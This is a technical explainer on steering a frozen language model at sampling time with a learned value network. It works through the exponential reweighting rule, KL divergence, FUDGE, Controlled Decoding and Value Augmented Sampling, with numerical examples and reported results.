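# Steering a language model by reweighting its sampling with a learned value network

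## How a value network can reweight a language model's next token

Token-wise reweighting steers a language model as it generates text, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). A second network, the value network, takes the unfinished text and predicts, for each candidate next token, how good the finished text will be if that token is chosen. The method raises the probability of tokens with good predicted outcomes and lowers that of tokens with poor ones, then samples the next token. It is useful for people who want politer, shorter or more accurate text from a model whose weights they cannot change or prefer not to.

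Researchers have built such systems since 2021, under names including guided decoding, controlled decoding and value augmented sampling. The systems differ in what the value network should learn and where in a text its predictions should affect sampling, but nearly all use the same central formula, which is short enough to work by hand.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and a model's vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. The software running the model draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of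 a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling is between the two. It keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. Removing the rest matters because tens of thousands of tokens that are each absurd in context can together have a few per cent of the probability, which is enough for some of them to be drawn in a text several hundred tokens long.

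The language model under steering is the base model. Its weights stay fixed, and π_ref denotes its distribution.

### Rewards arrive at the end

A reward is a number that measures how good a finished text is. Sometimes a rule computes it, for example by giving one point for the right answer to a sum or a lower score to a longer text. For qualities that no rule captures, such as helpfulness, developers train a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to score the preferred answer above the other. The network outputs its score at the last token.

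The best-known ways of using such judgements change the model's weights and need only finished answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, scores answers that the model has written and adjusts the weights in steps of limited size, so that tokens which led to better-than-expected scores become more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, adjusting the weights to widen the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

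Best-of-n selection ranks complete answers instead of reweighting the next token. The base model writes n answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. This takes roughly n times as much computation as writing one answer. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, divides strategies into training-based and training-free, and classes reward-guided decoding as training-free. That label can mislead, because only the base model stays unchanged. Developers still train the value network by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to its weights, just as PPO and DPO do to the language model's weights.

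### The value of an unfinished text

Reweighting needs a score for each candidate token before the text is finished, and a reward that scores only finished text cannot provide one. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward as zero at every token until the end-of-text token, where it equals the score of the whole text. At token eleven, an unfinished answer that went wrong at token ten therefore has the same reward of zero as one that is going well.

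Some systems run the reward model directly on the fragment. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises this practice because it gives noisy signals at single tokens. The noise arises because the reward model was trained on complete answers, and fragments differ from them in ways unrelated to quality, such as the missing conclusion in the first half of a correct proof.

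Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, make a similar criticism of classifiers borrowed from other tasks, and they give an example of what such classifiers miss. The task is to continue the gloomy opening "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. Their language model gave "bad" the highest probability, and from there the sentence stayed gloomy. A search that looked a few tokens ahead chose "person", which left room for a cheerful ending. A sentiment score for the fragment alone would have helped little, because "person" is not a cheerful word and its value here depends on how the sentence can continue.

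A value network predicts the value of an unfinished text, which is the average reward the text would end up with if the base model wrote the rest. (A second definition, used later, gives extra weight to rare good endings.) One can also estimate this value by letting the base model finish the text several times, scoring each result and taking the mean. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) did this with ten completions per unfinished text to check how accurate its value network was. Generating text this way would take far too much computation, because testing 20 candidate tokens at each of 200 positions, with ten completions per candidate, requires 40,000 completions for one answer.

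Developers do most of the computation in advance. They have the base model write many texts, score each completed text, and train a network to predict that score from beginnings of various lengths. Similar beginnings can lead to texts with different scores, and the network minimizes its squared error by predicting their average. Each score is only a noisy estimate of that average, so training requires a great many texts.

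A schematic in Lambert's book shows a value network's predictions over a short arithmetic answer. The reward is 0 at every token except the last, where it is 0.73, while the predictions climb from 0.45 through 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 to 0.73. The schematic depicts PPO, which also trains a value network and uses it as a baseline for deciding which tokens did better than expected. Practitioners usually discard this network once training ends, which is the waste that the title of Liu and colleagues' paper refers to. PPO's value network has to track a language model that changes during training, whereas a value network trained for a frozen base model has a fixed target. Han and colleagues conjecture that the moving target is one reason why PPO can settle on poor solutions.

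Process reward models, like value networks, score unfinished work, but they rate the individual steps of a piece of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert points out that such a label concerns the step and need not reflect whether the reasoning is on the right path. A step can be correct without helping to reach a solution, in which case its process reward is high and its value is low. The names make the two easy to confuse, since some papers call a value network a process verifier, while others call it a prefix scorer or a valuation network.

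### The reweighting rule

With a value network in hand, the rule takes one line:

new probability of a token ∝ π_ref(token) × exp(λ × value of the text with that token added)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every candidate token and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. The number λ is the steering strength. At λ = 0 every factor equals 1, so the base model's probabilities are unchanged. Mudgal and colleagues write the rule in this notation; Han and colleagues call the strength β, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, write it as 1/η. Because λ is used only during sampling, a user can change it between answers without retraining.

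Reweighting multiplies the odds between two tokens by exp(λ × the difference in their values), where λ is the steering strength. A value network that overrates every continuation by the same amount therefore does no harm. Errors that favour one token over another do distort the odds, and the distortion grows with λ. A mistaken difference of 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 2 and by a factor of about 150 at λ = 10. Because reweighting multiplies the base model's probabilities, it cannot introduce a token to which the base model gives zero probability.

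Why an exponential, of all functions? It comes from a trade-off. More reward is good, but a steered model that strays far from the base model risks losing the fluency and knowledge that made the base model worth using. The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a steered distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q‖p) = the sum over all tokens of q(token) × ln( q(token) / p(token) )

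The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The average is over q, the steered model's choices, so the divergence is largest when the steered model often picks tokens that the base model would hardly ever pick.

For a single token, the reweighted distribution q* is the unique choice of q that maximizes λ × (average value) − KL(q‖p). If Z is the total by which the rule divides, substituting the rule into this expression gives ln Z − KL(q‖q*). The term ln Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖q*) is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise. A larger λ gives value more weight relative to divergence from p.

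Lambert carries out the same derivation for whole answers. The optimum is again the base probability times an exponential of the reward, but the total Z sums over every answer the model could write, which nobody can compute. At the token level, Z sums over only the vocabulary. However, Zhou and colleagues show that optimizing each token separately gives the best distribution over whole answers only if the network predicts one particular kind of value.

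### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose a restaurant review so far ends with "The soup was", and only three tokens can come next. The reward measures how favourable the finished review is. The base model gives "cold" a probability of 0.6, "fine" 0.3 and "superb" 0.1. The value network predicts final rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

At λ = 2, the factors are exp(0.4) = 1.49, exp(1.0) = 2.72 and exp(1.8) = 6.05. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.895, 0.815 and 0.605, which total 2.316. Dividing each product by that total gives the new distribution. The same calculation applies to the other strengths.

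| | Value | Base model (λ = 0) | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| "fine" | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| "superb" | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Average value | – | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence (nats) | – | 0 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 2.0 |
| Entropy (nats) | – | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

At λ = 2, the goal is twice the average value minus the divergence. The reweighted distribution scores 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the base model. Writing "superb" every time scores −0.50, because its high value does not make up for a divergence of 2.3 nats.

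Each further gain in value also requires a larger divergence from the base model. Going from the base model to λ = 2 raises the average value by 0.13 and adds 0.14 nats of divergence, while going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 raises it by 0.16 but adds more than a nat. These figures are for one token, and the divergences add up over an answer, so a hundred tokens at 0.14 nats each would come to 14 nats. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats per answer, on the ground that models beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. In practice, many tokens add almost no divergence, because the plausible candidates have nearly equal values and the rule hardly changes their probabilities.

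Entropy, in the last row of the table, measures how uncertain the choice of token is. It is minus the average logarithm of the token probabilities, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero when one token is certain, and its maximum for three tokens is ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options: about 2.5 for the base model, almost 3 at λ = 2, and 1.3 at λ = 10.

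Mild steering spread probability more evenly across the three tokens, while strong steering concentrated nearly all of it on "superb". This happened because "cold", the most likely token under the base model, had the lowest value (0.2), and "superb" had the highest (0.9). Increasing λ first moved probability away from "cold", which evened out the three tokens, and then raised "superb" above the others. By λ = 5 the entropy was already slightly below its starting point. If the values of "cold" and "superb" had been swapped, any amount of steering would have narrowed the distribution.

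## FUDGE and Controlled Decoding: from a text classifier to a value network

The reweighting rule began as a way to impose a yes-or-no property on text. Yang and Klein (2021) introduced *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation, where a discriminator is a classifier) to make a language model keep to a topic, write in metre or translate into formal English. The method needs only next-token probabilities from the model. This mattered in practice because users of OpenAI's GPT-3 could not obtain gradients from it at the time. They therefore could not use the strongest rival method, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which uses gradients to adjust a model's internal activations as it generates text.

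Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the base model until one has the desired property, so it needs no classifier for unfinished text. The accepted texts follow exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on that property. But if only one text in a thousand has the property, each accepted text takes a thousand attempts on average.

### Bayes' theorem, one token at a time

Let *a* stand for "the finished text has the property". Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the next token on the condition that *a* will turn out true:

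P(token | text so far, *a*) = P(token | text so far) × P(*a* | text so far, token) / P(*a* | text so far)

The first factor on the right is the base model's probability for the token. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so we can leave it out and divide by the sum over all candidates at the end. A classifier can estimate the remaining factor, P(*a* | text so far, token), which is the chance that the text will end up with the property if this token comes next.

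Yang and Klein illustrate the rule with formality as the property and "want" and "prefer" among the candidates for the next word. Suppose these are the only two candidates and, with invented numbers, that the base model gives "want" a probability of 0.7 and "prefer" 0.3. Suppose also that the text turns out formal 20% of the time after "want" and 80% of the time after "prefer". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of leading to formal text gives 0.14 and 0.24. Dividing these by their total, 0.38, gives new probabilities of 0.37 for "want" and 0.63 for "prefer". The total is also the probability, before the next word is chosen, that the text will turn out formal, so it is the denominator omitted from the calculation.

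Each token's probability changes by the ratio of P(*a*) after the token to P(*a*) before it. Multiplying these ratios over a whole text cancels every intermediate term and leaves P(*a*) for the finished text, which is 1 or 0, divided by P(*a*) for the prompt. With a perfect classifier, the method would therefore reproduce the distribution of rejection sampling in a single pass. Texts without the property would never appear, and the others would keep their relative probabilities. Real classifiers make errors, and Yang and Klein also scored only the 200 tokens that the base model ranked highest at each position, so they could not guarantee the property in every text.

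### Training the classifier on every prefix

The labels describe finished texts, but the classifier has to score unfinished ones. Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after its first token, after its second and so on, and gave every prefix the label of the full text. A formal sentence of twenty tokens therefore yields twenty training examples, all labelled "formal", although the first may be just the word "I". Other sentences that begin with "I" have the opposite label, so the classifier can fit both only by assigning "I" a probability of "formal" between 0 and 1.

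Earlier methods of this kind, known as weighted decoding, favoured tokens that already displayed the property. Yang and Klein instead train the classifier to predict whether the finished text will have the property. In one of their verses, a line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have made sense but come too early. The system chose "pretty" first, so the line ended with "That's pretty clear" and the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable.

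The verse comes from their most demanding test. For each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the system received the first line of the closing couplet and had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. The base model was GPT2-Medium, which was small even then. Three classifiers, each a small recurrent network, predicted metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The system added their log-probabilities, which treats the three conditions as independent. The classifiers were trained on ten million texts generated by GPT2-Medium, which contained essentially no correct couplets. A rule-based program checked the system's results.

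| | Lines meeting all three conditions | Grammaticality (0 to 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0.52 | 44 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.54 | 61 |
| Fine-tuned model | 21% | 0.44 | 56 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 71 |
| Shakespeare | 45% | 0.29 | 334 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to another language model, and ordinary prose has a low value. The metrics are a poor guide to Shakespeare's own lines, because the checker rejects his loose rhymes and old pronunciations and the quality measures suit modern English. They are more useful for comparing the steered model with the base model. Steering raised the success rate from 0% to 44%, but made grammaticality and perplexity somewhat worse. The variety of words across the lines rose slightly, which Yang and Klein attribute to the constraint forcing the model into less probable wording.

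Steering did little harm to the text in a second task, where the property was easier to satisfy. The system had to keep 80-token passages on a topic, such as space or politics, defined by a list of words. Human raters compared 420 pairs of passages and judged 78% of the steered passages to be on topic, against 16% of the base model's. They also rated the steered passages slightly more fluent (4.30 against 4.11 out of 5). A weighted-decoding baseline, which simply raised the probability of the listed words, often repeated them. Raters found 49% of its passages on topic and gave it 2.50 for fluency. Both methods multiply the base model's probabilities, so the gap is good evidence that predicting how the text will turn out improves the results.

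FUDGE, as derived from Bayes' theorem, has no parameter for steering strength. Yang and Klein noted that multiplying the classifier's log-probabilities by a constant could tighten control, but they chose not to do this for the couplets because the result would no longer follow from the theorem. In the topic task, the number of listed words that should appear already acted as such a constant. Raising it from 4 to 8 increased the average count of fresh topic words per passage from 0.59 to 0.76, and perplexity from 41 to 57. The theory did not explain what objective would make 8 the right setting.

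### From a property to a reward

Controlled Decoding (Mudgal and colleagues at Google, ICML 2024) gave that explanation. It replaced the yes-or-no property with a reward of any size, and the classifier with a value network.

The two systems are closely related but multiply token probabilities by different factors. If a text earns a reward of 1 for having the property and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the probability that FUDGE's classifier estimates. FUDGE multiplies by this probability directly, whereas Controlled Decoding multiplies by the exponential of λ times the expected reward. If two tokens lead to a formal text 10% and 1% of the time, FUDGE multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 10. The exponential rule multiplies them by exp(0.09), or about 1.09, at λ = 1, and matches FUDGE only at a λ of about 26. Using the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the value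 and setting λ to 1 gives FUDGE's rule exactly.

Mudgal and colleagues derived the exponential from an objective for a single token. Its first part is the advantage, which is the average value after the next token, under the steered probabilities, minus the value before it. The base model's advantage is always zero, because the value of an unfinished text is already the average over whatever the base model may write next. In the restaurant review that begins "The soup was", steering at λ = 2 had an advantage of 0.13. The second part is the KL divergence from the base model's next-token distribution:

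objective = λ × advantage − KL divergence

Subtracting the value before the token does not change the best distribution, because that value is the same whichever token comes next. This leaves the usual trade-off between value and divergence, which the exponential rule solves.

PPO and DPO optimize a different objective, which trades reward against divergence over whole answers. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledged that their token-wise version is more restrictive, but compared all methods on the whole-answer measure. FUDGE is exact over a whole text because certain terms cancel, and they no longer cancel when the plain value is exponentiated. Zhou and colleagues later proved that the plain value is the wrong quantity to predict for the whole-answer objective.

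### Two targets for training

The value network should learn the true value of every unfinished text, but these values are unknown, so Mudgal and colleagues trained it on two substitutes.

The first, which they call CD-FUDGE, is the reward that the finished text received. Each prefix of a text gets that reward as its target, just as each prefix in FUDGE got the whole text's label. Minimising the squared error then trains the network to predict the average reward, as *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also points out. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, gradient descent on the observed rewards converges to the same solution as gradient descent on the true values.

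The proof requires the base model to have generated the training texts. FUDGE met this condition for couplets and topics but not for formal translation, where Yang and Klein trained the classifier on an existing collection of sentences labelled for formality. That classifier estimates how formal a partial sentence will become if the collection's writers finish it, rather than the base model.

The second target, CD-Q, comes from an identity named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an unfinished text equals the average value one token later:

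value(text) = sum over all tokens of π_ref(token) × value(text with that token added)

For "The soup was", the CD-Q target is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the base model went on to write a review that praised the soup but harshly criticized the service, and the final reward was 0.3, the CD-FUDGE target would be 0.3. Another review with the same opening might give a target of 0.8. CD-Q reduces this randomness by averaging over the possible next tokens, but the values it averages are the network's own current predictions. The target contains a real reward only at the end-of-text token, so most targets are uninformative early in training, and accuracy has to spread backwards from the ends of the texts. During each update, the training procedure holds the target fixed and adjusts only the prediction.

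Mudgal and colleagues took this approach from deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games. Developers can train on texts from any source because the average is weighted by the base model's probabilities, but they need those probabilities throughout training. Zhou and colleagues call training deep networks on their own predictions notoriously unstable. However, when Mudgal and colleagues used both networks to predict the length of finished answers, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

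### Choosing among blocks

A trained value network can also be used to choose between blocks of tokens instead of reweighting single tokens. In this method, called block-wise selection, the base model samples K continuations of M tokens each. The system keeps the continuation with the highest predicted value and repeats the step from there until it keeps a block containing the end-of-text token. The base model's sampling within each block is unchanged.

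If M is as long as the answer, block-wise selection becomes best-of-n selection with the value network in place of the reward. (Mudgal and colleagues call best-of-n "best-of-K", but here n counts complete answers and K counts continuations of a block.) For equal K and n, the two methods generate about the same number of tokens. Block-wise selection can show the user each block as soon as it is chosen, whereas best-of-n can't show anything until all n answers are complete, which matters for long answers such as essays.

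For best-of-n there is a simple upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Mudgal and colleagues extended it to blocks by adding up one such term per block:

KL divergence ≤ ( ln K − (K − 1)/K ) × number of blocks

The number of blocks is the length of the answer divided by M, rounded up, and the bound averages over prompts. With K = 6, each block contributes at most 0.96 nats, so the bound for a three-block answer is 2.88. Best-of-n with n = 50 has almost the same bound, 2.93, but the base model has to generate fifty answers for it, compared with the equivalent of about six when choosing block by block. Three choices among six options can reach many more combinations than six complete answers can, provided that the value network scores promising blocks above poor ones.

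Mudgal and colleagues plotted the two selection methods at these bounds because their true divergence is hard to measure. For the other methods, they estimated the divergence itself. The true divergence of block-wise selection cannot exceed its bound, so the method may perform better at a given divergence than their graphs show.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, both as the base model and as the starting point for the value networks, so the steering network was as large as the model it steered. The baselines were best-of-n, PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra protection against overfitting.

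In the first experiment, the reward was the length of the answer on a logarithmic scale. Length is a convenient test reward because it can be measured exactly and an answer cannot score well without being long. Block-wise selection with a CD-Q network and K = 6 obtained nearly the same length and divergence as best-of-n with n = 50. Token-wise reweighting did less well, but with either training target it produced longer answers than DPO or IPO at the same divergence. Block-wise selection with the CD-FUDGE network did much worse, and Mudgal and colleagues suspected that its noisy predictions were the cause. That is plausible, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours blocks that the network overrates.

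Length is also easy to predict halfway through a text. The second experiment tested helpfulness and harmlessness, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's human preference data. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged how often the steered answer was better than the base model's. Token-wise reweighting gained little over the training-based methods, though Han and colleagues got a different result. Block-wise selection gained a great deal with either network, but neither version matched best-of-n. In a third experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, block-wise selection beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-n.

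The quality of the value networks partly explains the shortfall. Mudgal and colleagues tested them on 1,500 pairs of finished answers from the preference data and counted how often they gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.709 |
| Value network, CD-Q target | 0.631 |
| Value network, CD-FUDGE target | 0.629 |

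This test should have been easier than scoring partial answers, because the value of a finished answer is its reward. The networks only had to reproduce the reward model's score, without forecasting anything. They still lost nearly eight percentage points, and there is little reason to expect them to do better on partial answers. Best-of-n avoids this loss by using the reward model directly. Mudgal and colleagues attributed the loss to noisy training data and described the test as a necessary check that does not establish reliability.

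Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same divergence. This is probably because short continuations seldom differ much in true value, so the network's errors determine more of the choices, while every choice still adds to the divergence. Mudgal and colleagues did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens, reasoning that the savings over best-of-n would disappear.

Other experiments applied block-wise selection to a DPO-trained model. With K = 8, it reached about the same win rate and divergence as with K = 32 on the original model. DPO training and selection each contributed about half of the total divergence of 5 nats. At equal computation, whether block-wise selection beat best-of-n depended on the reward. For length, block-wise selection on the original model beat best-of-n on a DPO model at 4, 8 and 16 samples, by a margin that grew with the number of samples. For helpfulness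 and harmlessness, the two methods tied when both used the DPO model and four samples.

### Several rewards and other base models

Because the base model stays fixed, a user can combine value networks in a weighted sum when generating text. Mudgal and colleagues found that selecting only for helpfulness and harmlessness made answers longer, a common side effect of learned rewards. Adding a penalty for predicted length brought answers back to their original length but lowered the win rate somewhat. Changing the balance between the reward and the length penalty required only a different weight, whereas PPO or DPO would have needed another training run. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) builds on this approach. It trains one value network per reward on the CD-FUDGE target, recomputes the weights as the text is generated, and keeps one of K sampled continuations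 at each step.

The value networks also worked with base models they had not been trained for. Mudgal and colleagues used the CD-Q network for length with PaLM 2-S and the one for helpfulness and harmlessness with PaLM 2-XS, and in both cases block-wise selection performed on a par with best-of-n. For helpfulness, that is a better result than with the original base model, which is odd because a value network predicts how one particular model will finish a text. The transfer presumably succeeded because models of one family finish texts in similar ways. Mudgal and colleagues did not test a model from another developer.

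A retest on newer models was less encouraging. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied Controlled Decoding token by token to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The average reward rose from 2.76 to 3.09 on Anthropic's preference data and from 2.95 to 3.10 on a set of Reddit questions. ARGS, which runs the reward model directly on unfinished text, reached 3.23 and 3.26 without a value network, despite the known objections to scoring fragments. However, it was slow, taking about 14 seconds per answer. All these scores come from the reward model used for steering, so they are weak evidence of quality as a person would judge it. The value network was also lighter than in the original work and took only the base model's last hidden layer as input.

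Wang and colleagues raised the two averages to 3.23 and 3.37 by passing the reward through an S-shaped curve before training, centred on a threshold they computed separately for each prompt. A steeper curve brings the reward closer to pass or fail, and the value network closer to estimating the probability of passing, as FUDGE's classifier did. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the other base model they tried, Controlled Decoding with the original reward brought no improvement on either dataset, and they left that version out of their main comparison for that model.

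## Value Augmented Sampling: reweighting the most likely tokens

Mudgal and colleagues gained little on helpfulness and harmlessness from token-wise reweighting. Han and colleagues at MIT independently developed nearly the same method, Value Augmented Sampling, and got much better results. With GPT-4 as the judge, a single steered answer did about as well as the best of 128 answers from the base model. Like Controlled Decoding, Value Augmented Sampling predicts the plain value and applies the exponential rule, but it trains the value network differently and scores a different set of tokens.

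### Training the value network

Han and colleagues train the value network on scored answers from the frozen base model, a language model already fine-tuned on examples of the task. The value network is a second language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of token probabilities.

Each prefix of an answer then needs a target. CD-FUDGE uses the final reward, which is right on average but noisy. CD-Q uses the network's own predictions one token later, which vary less but may be wrong. Value Augmented Sampling blends the two using TD(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (TD stands for temporal difference). The λ is a training parameter unrelated to the steering strength, so b will stand for this parameter below.

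The TD(λ) target is a weighted average of the network's predictions at every later point in the sampled answer and the reward at the end. The prediction n tokens later has weight (1 − b) × bⁿ⁻¹, and the reward has the remaining weight. Suppose three tokens remain, the network predicts 0.5 after the first and 0.4 after the second, and the finished answer gets a reward of 0.3. With b = 0.95, the weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, and the target is 0.31. With b = 0.5, they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the target is 0.425. When b = 1, the target is just the reward, as in CD-FUDGE. Setting b = 0 makes it the prediction one token later, which is CD-Q's target except that it uses one sampled token instead of averaging over all possible next tokens.

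Most of the experiments used b = 0.95. The reward then has 63% of the weight when ten tokens remain, but less than 1% when a hundred remain. The network therefore learns the value of early prefixes mostly from its own predictions a few dozen tokens later.

Two comparisons support the blend. Setting b to 0 slightly lowered the reward on a summarisation task. On a dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred the blended version's answers 65% of the time over those from a version trained the same way but with b set to 1. So noise in whole-answer rewards seems to do more harm than errors in the network's own predictions, although the two tests used different tasks and measures.

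More training data also helped. As the training set grew from 32,000 to 64,000 to 96,000 examples, the network's mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.811 to 0.676, and the reward of the steered answers rose from 0.287 to 0.355 to 0.411. The error fell most with the last increase, so more data would probably have helped further. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the "true" values, each of which was the average of only ten completions.

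### Scoring only the likeliest tokens

The value network reads the text with one candidate token added and returns one number. Llama 2, one of the base models, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so scoring all of them would take 32,000 evaluations at every position. Value Augmented Sampling scores only the k most probable tokens, typically 20:

1. The base model computes the probability of every possible next token.
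2. The value network scores the text with each of the k likeliest tokens added.
3. The program multiplies the probability of each of these k tokens by exp(λ × its value), where λ is again the steering strength.
4. It multiplies the probability of every other token by exp(λ × the average of the k values).
5. It rescales the results to add up to 1 and draws a token.

Leaving out step 4 lowered the reward considerably. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the 20 most likely tokens share 95% of the probability, every continuation has a value of −0.5, and λ is 5. All continuations are equally good, so steering should change nothing. Without step 4, however, the total weight of the 20 most likely tokens is multiplied by exp(−2.5), which reduces it from 0.95 to 0.078, while the other tokens keep their 0.05. After rescaling, the chance of drawing one of those other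 tokens rises from 5% to 39%. Step 4 keeps it at 5% by giving the other tokens the average value.

Another solution is to discard the other tokens. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a later system for steering by several rewards, keeps only the 40 most likely. This rules out absurd tokens but adds to the KL divergence. If the 40 tokens have 95% of the probability, restricting the choice to them adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, per token before any steering. Over a hundred tokens, that comes to about 5 nats.

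At a fixed strength of 5, Han and colleagues got higher rewards for concise summaries with k at 10 or 20 than at 100 or 200. They conjecture that a small k keeps the steered model close to the base model. Carleton and colleagues point out that the value network's estimates are more likely to be wrong for improbable candidates, which lie outside its training data.

### Results on 7B models

The main tests used LLaMA and Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, both as base models and as value networks. In the summarisation task, the system wrote one-sentence summaries of articles. Separate reward models scored each summary on whether the article supported all of it, whether it captured the main ideas, and whether it was concise. The dialogue task used Anthropic's preference data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answer from Value Augmented Sampling to a competing method's answer.

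| Rival | Summaries (average of three rewards) | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0% | 80.3% |
| PPO | 60.1% | 66.9% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% | – |
| FUDGE | 59.7% | 65.0% |
| DPO | – | 65.3% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1% | 54.3% |

The near-tie with best-of-128 is the most impressive result, since best-of-128 used the reward model itself and took more than four times as long. The other margins need more caution. Han and colleagues report the win rate over DPO as 65% in a chart but as 55% in their text. PPO never trained stably on the dialogue task, despite three implementations and more than 20 settings, so there the comparison is with a poor version of it. FUDGE learned to summarise from human labels instead of the reward model's scores. (Its dialogue version is the b = 1 variant of Value Augmented Sampling.)

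PPO obtained a higher reward for conciseness than Value Augmented Sampling, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from Value Augmented Sampling 56% of the time. This is a case of reward over-optimisation, because PPO raised the measured reward without a matching gain in quality.

Token-wise reweighting did much better here than in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, and the reason is unclear. The base model, training target and judge all differed, and no experiment varied them one at a time.

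Steering for dialogue also improved performance on a separate conversation test and did limited harm on an unrelated task. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the base model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and the steered model 4.29. On multiple-choice medical questions, which are unrelated to the reward, accuracy fell from 33.8% to 31.1% with steering and to 25.9% with DPO, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For the medical test, Han and colleagues chose versions of the two methods with equal win rates in dialogue, so stronger training alone does not explain DPO's larger loss.

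The value network can also be smaller than the model it steers. When Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, guided the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the steered dialogue answers to the base model's 68% of the time. With the 7B value network, the figure was 80%.

### Steering GPT-3.5 through its API

Value Augmented Sampling needs the base model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Han and colleagues used it to steer GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's API (the interface programs use to access the model) returned the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens, so they set k to 5.

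The task was to turn a request for a home into a sequence of commands for a search tool, such as setting the location and then the price limit. The training data were 8,000 requests with GPT-3.5's responses, and the reward was whether the commands succeeded. A Pythia 1B value network scored the five candidate tokens, and the program always took the one with the highest combined score instead of sampling.

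| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Description and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

Adding one example to the prompt helped far more than steering did. Steering added almost 22 percentage points with the example and only about 10 without it. This may be because the value network can promote a correct token only if it is among the five candidates, and the example made that more likely. The approach depends on an API that returns token probabilities, and the value network cannot reweight tokens that the API leaves out.

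### Changing the strength and combining rewards

To test how steering strength affects the output, Han and colleagues trained a value network to predict the length of an answer and used it to shorten one-paragraph explanations. As they raised the strength from 0 to 100, the average number of words fell steadily. The right range depends on the units of the reward, so a strength of 100 for length is not comparable to a strength of 5 for a learned reward.

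A second dial controlled formality. The casual explanation of curtains opened with "What's up, curtain?!?", while the formal one defined a curtain as "a type of window treatment". The dial sometimes changed the content as well as the style. For peripheral vascular disease, the casual version was a single question about blood not flowing through the arms or legs, with no explanation of the disease.

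Like Controlled Decoding, Value Augmented Sampling combines rewards by adding the predicted values in a weighted sum. For the plain value this is exact, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If a reward is 70% helpfulness and 30% brevity, its plain value is 0.7 times the value for helpfulness plus 0.3 times the value for brevity. With the three summarisation rewards weighted equally, Value Augmented Sampling outperformed both PPO trained on their sum and Rewarded Soup, which trains one PPO model per reward and averages the models' weights. When trained on the sum, PPO kept switching between the rewards and ended up doing badly on one of them.

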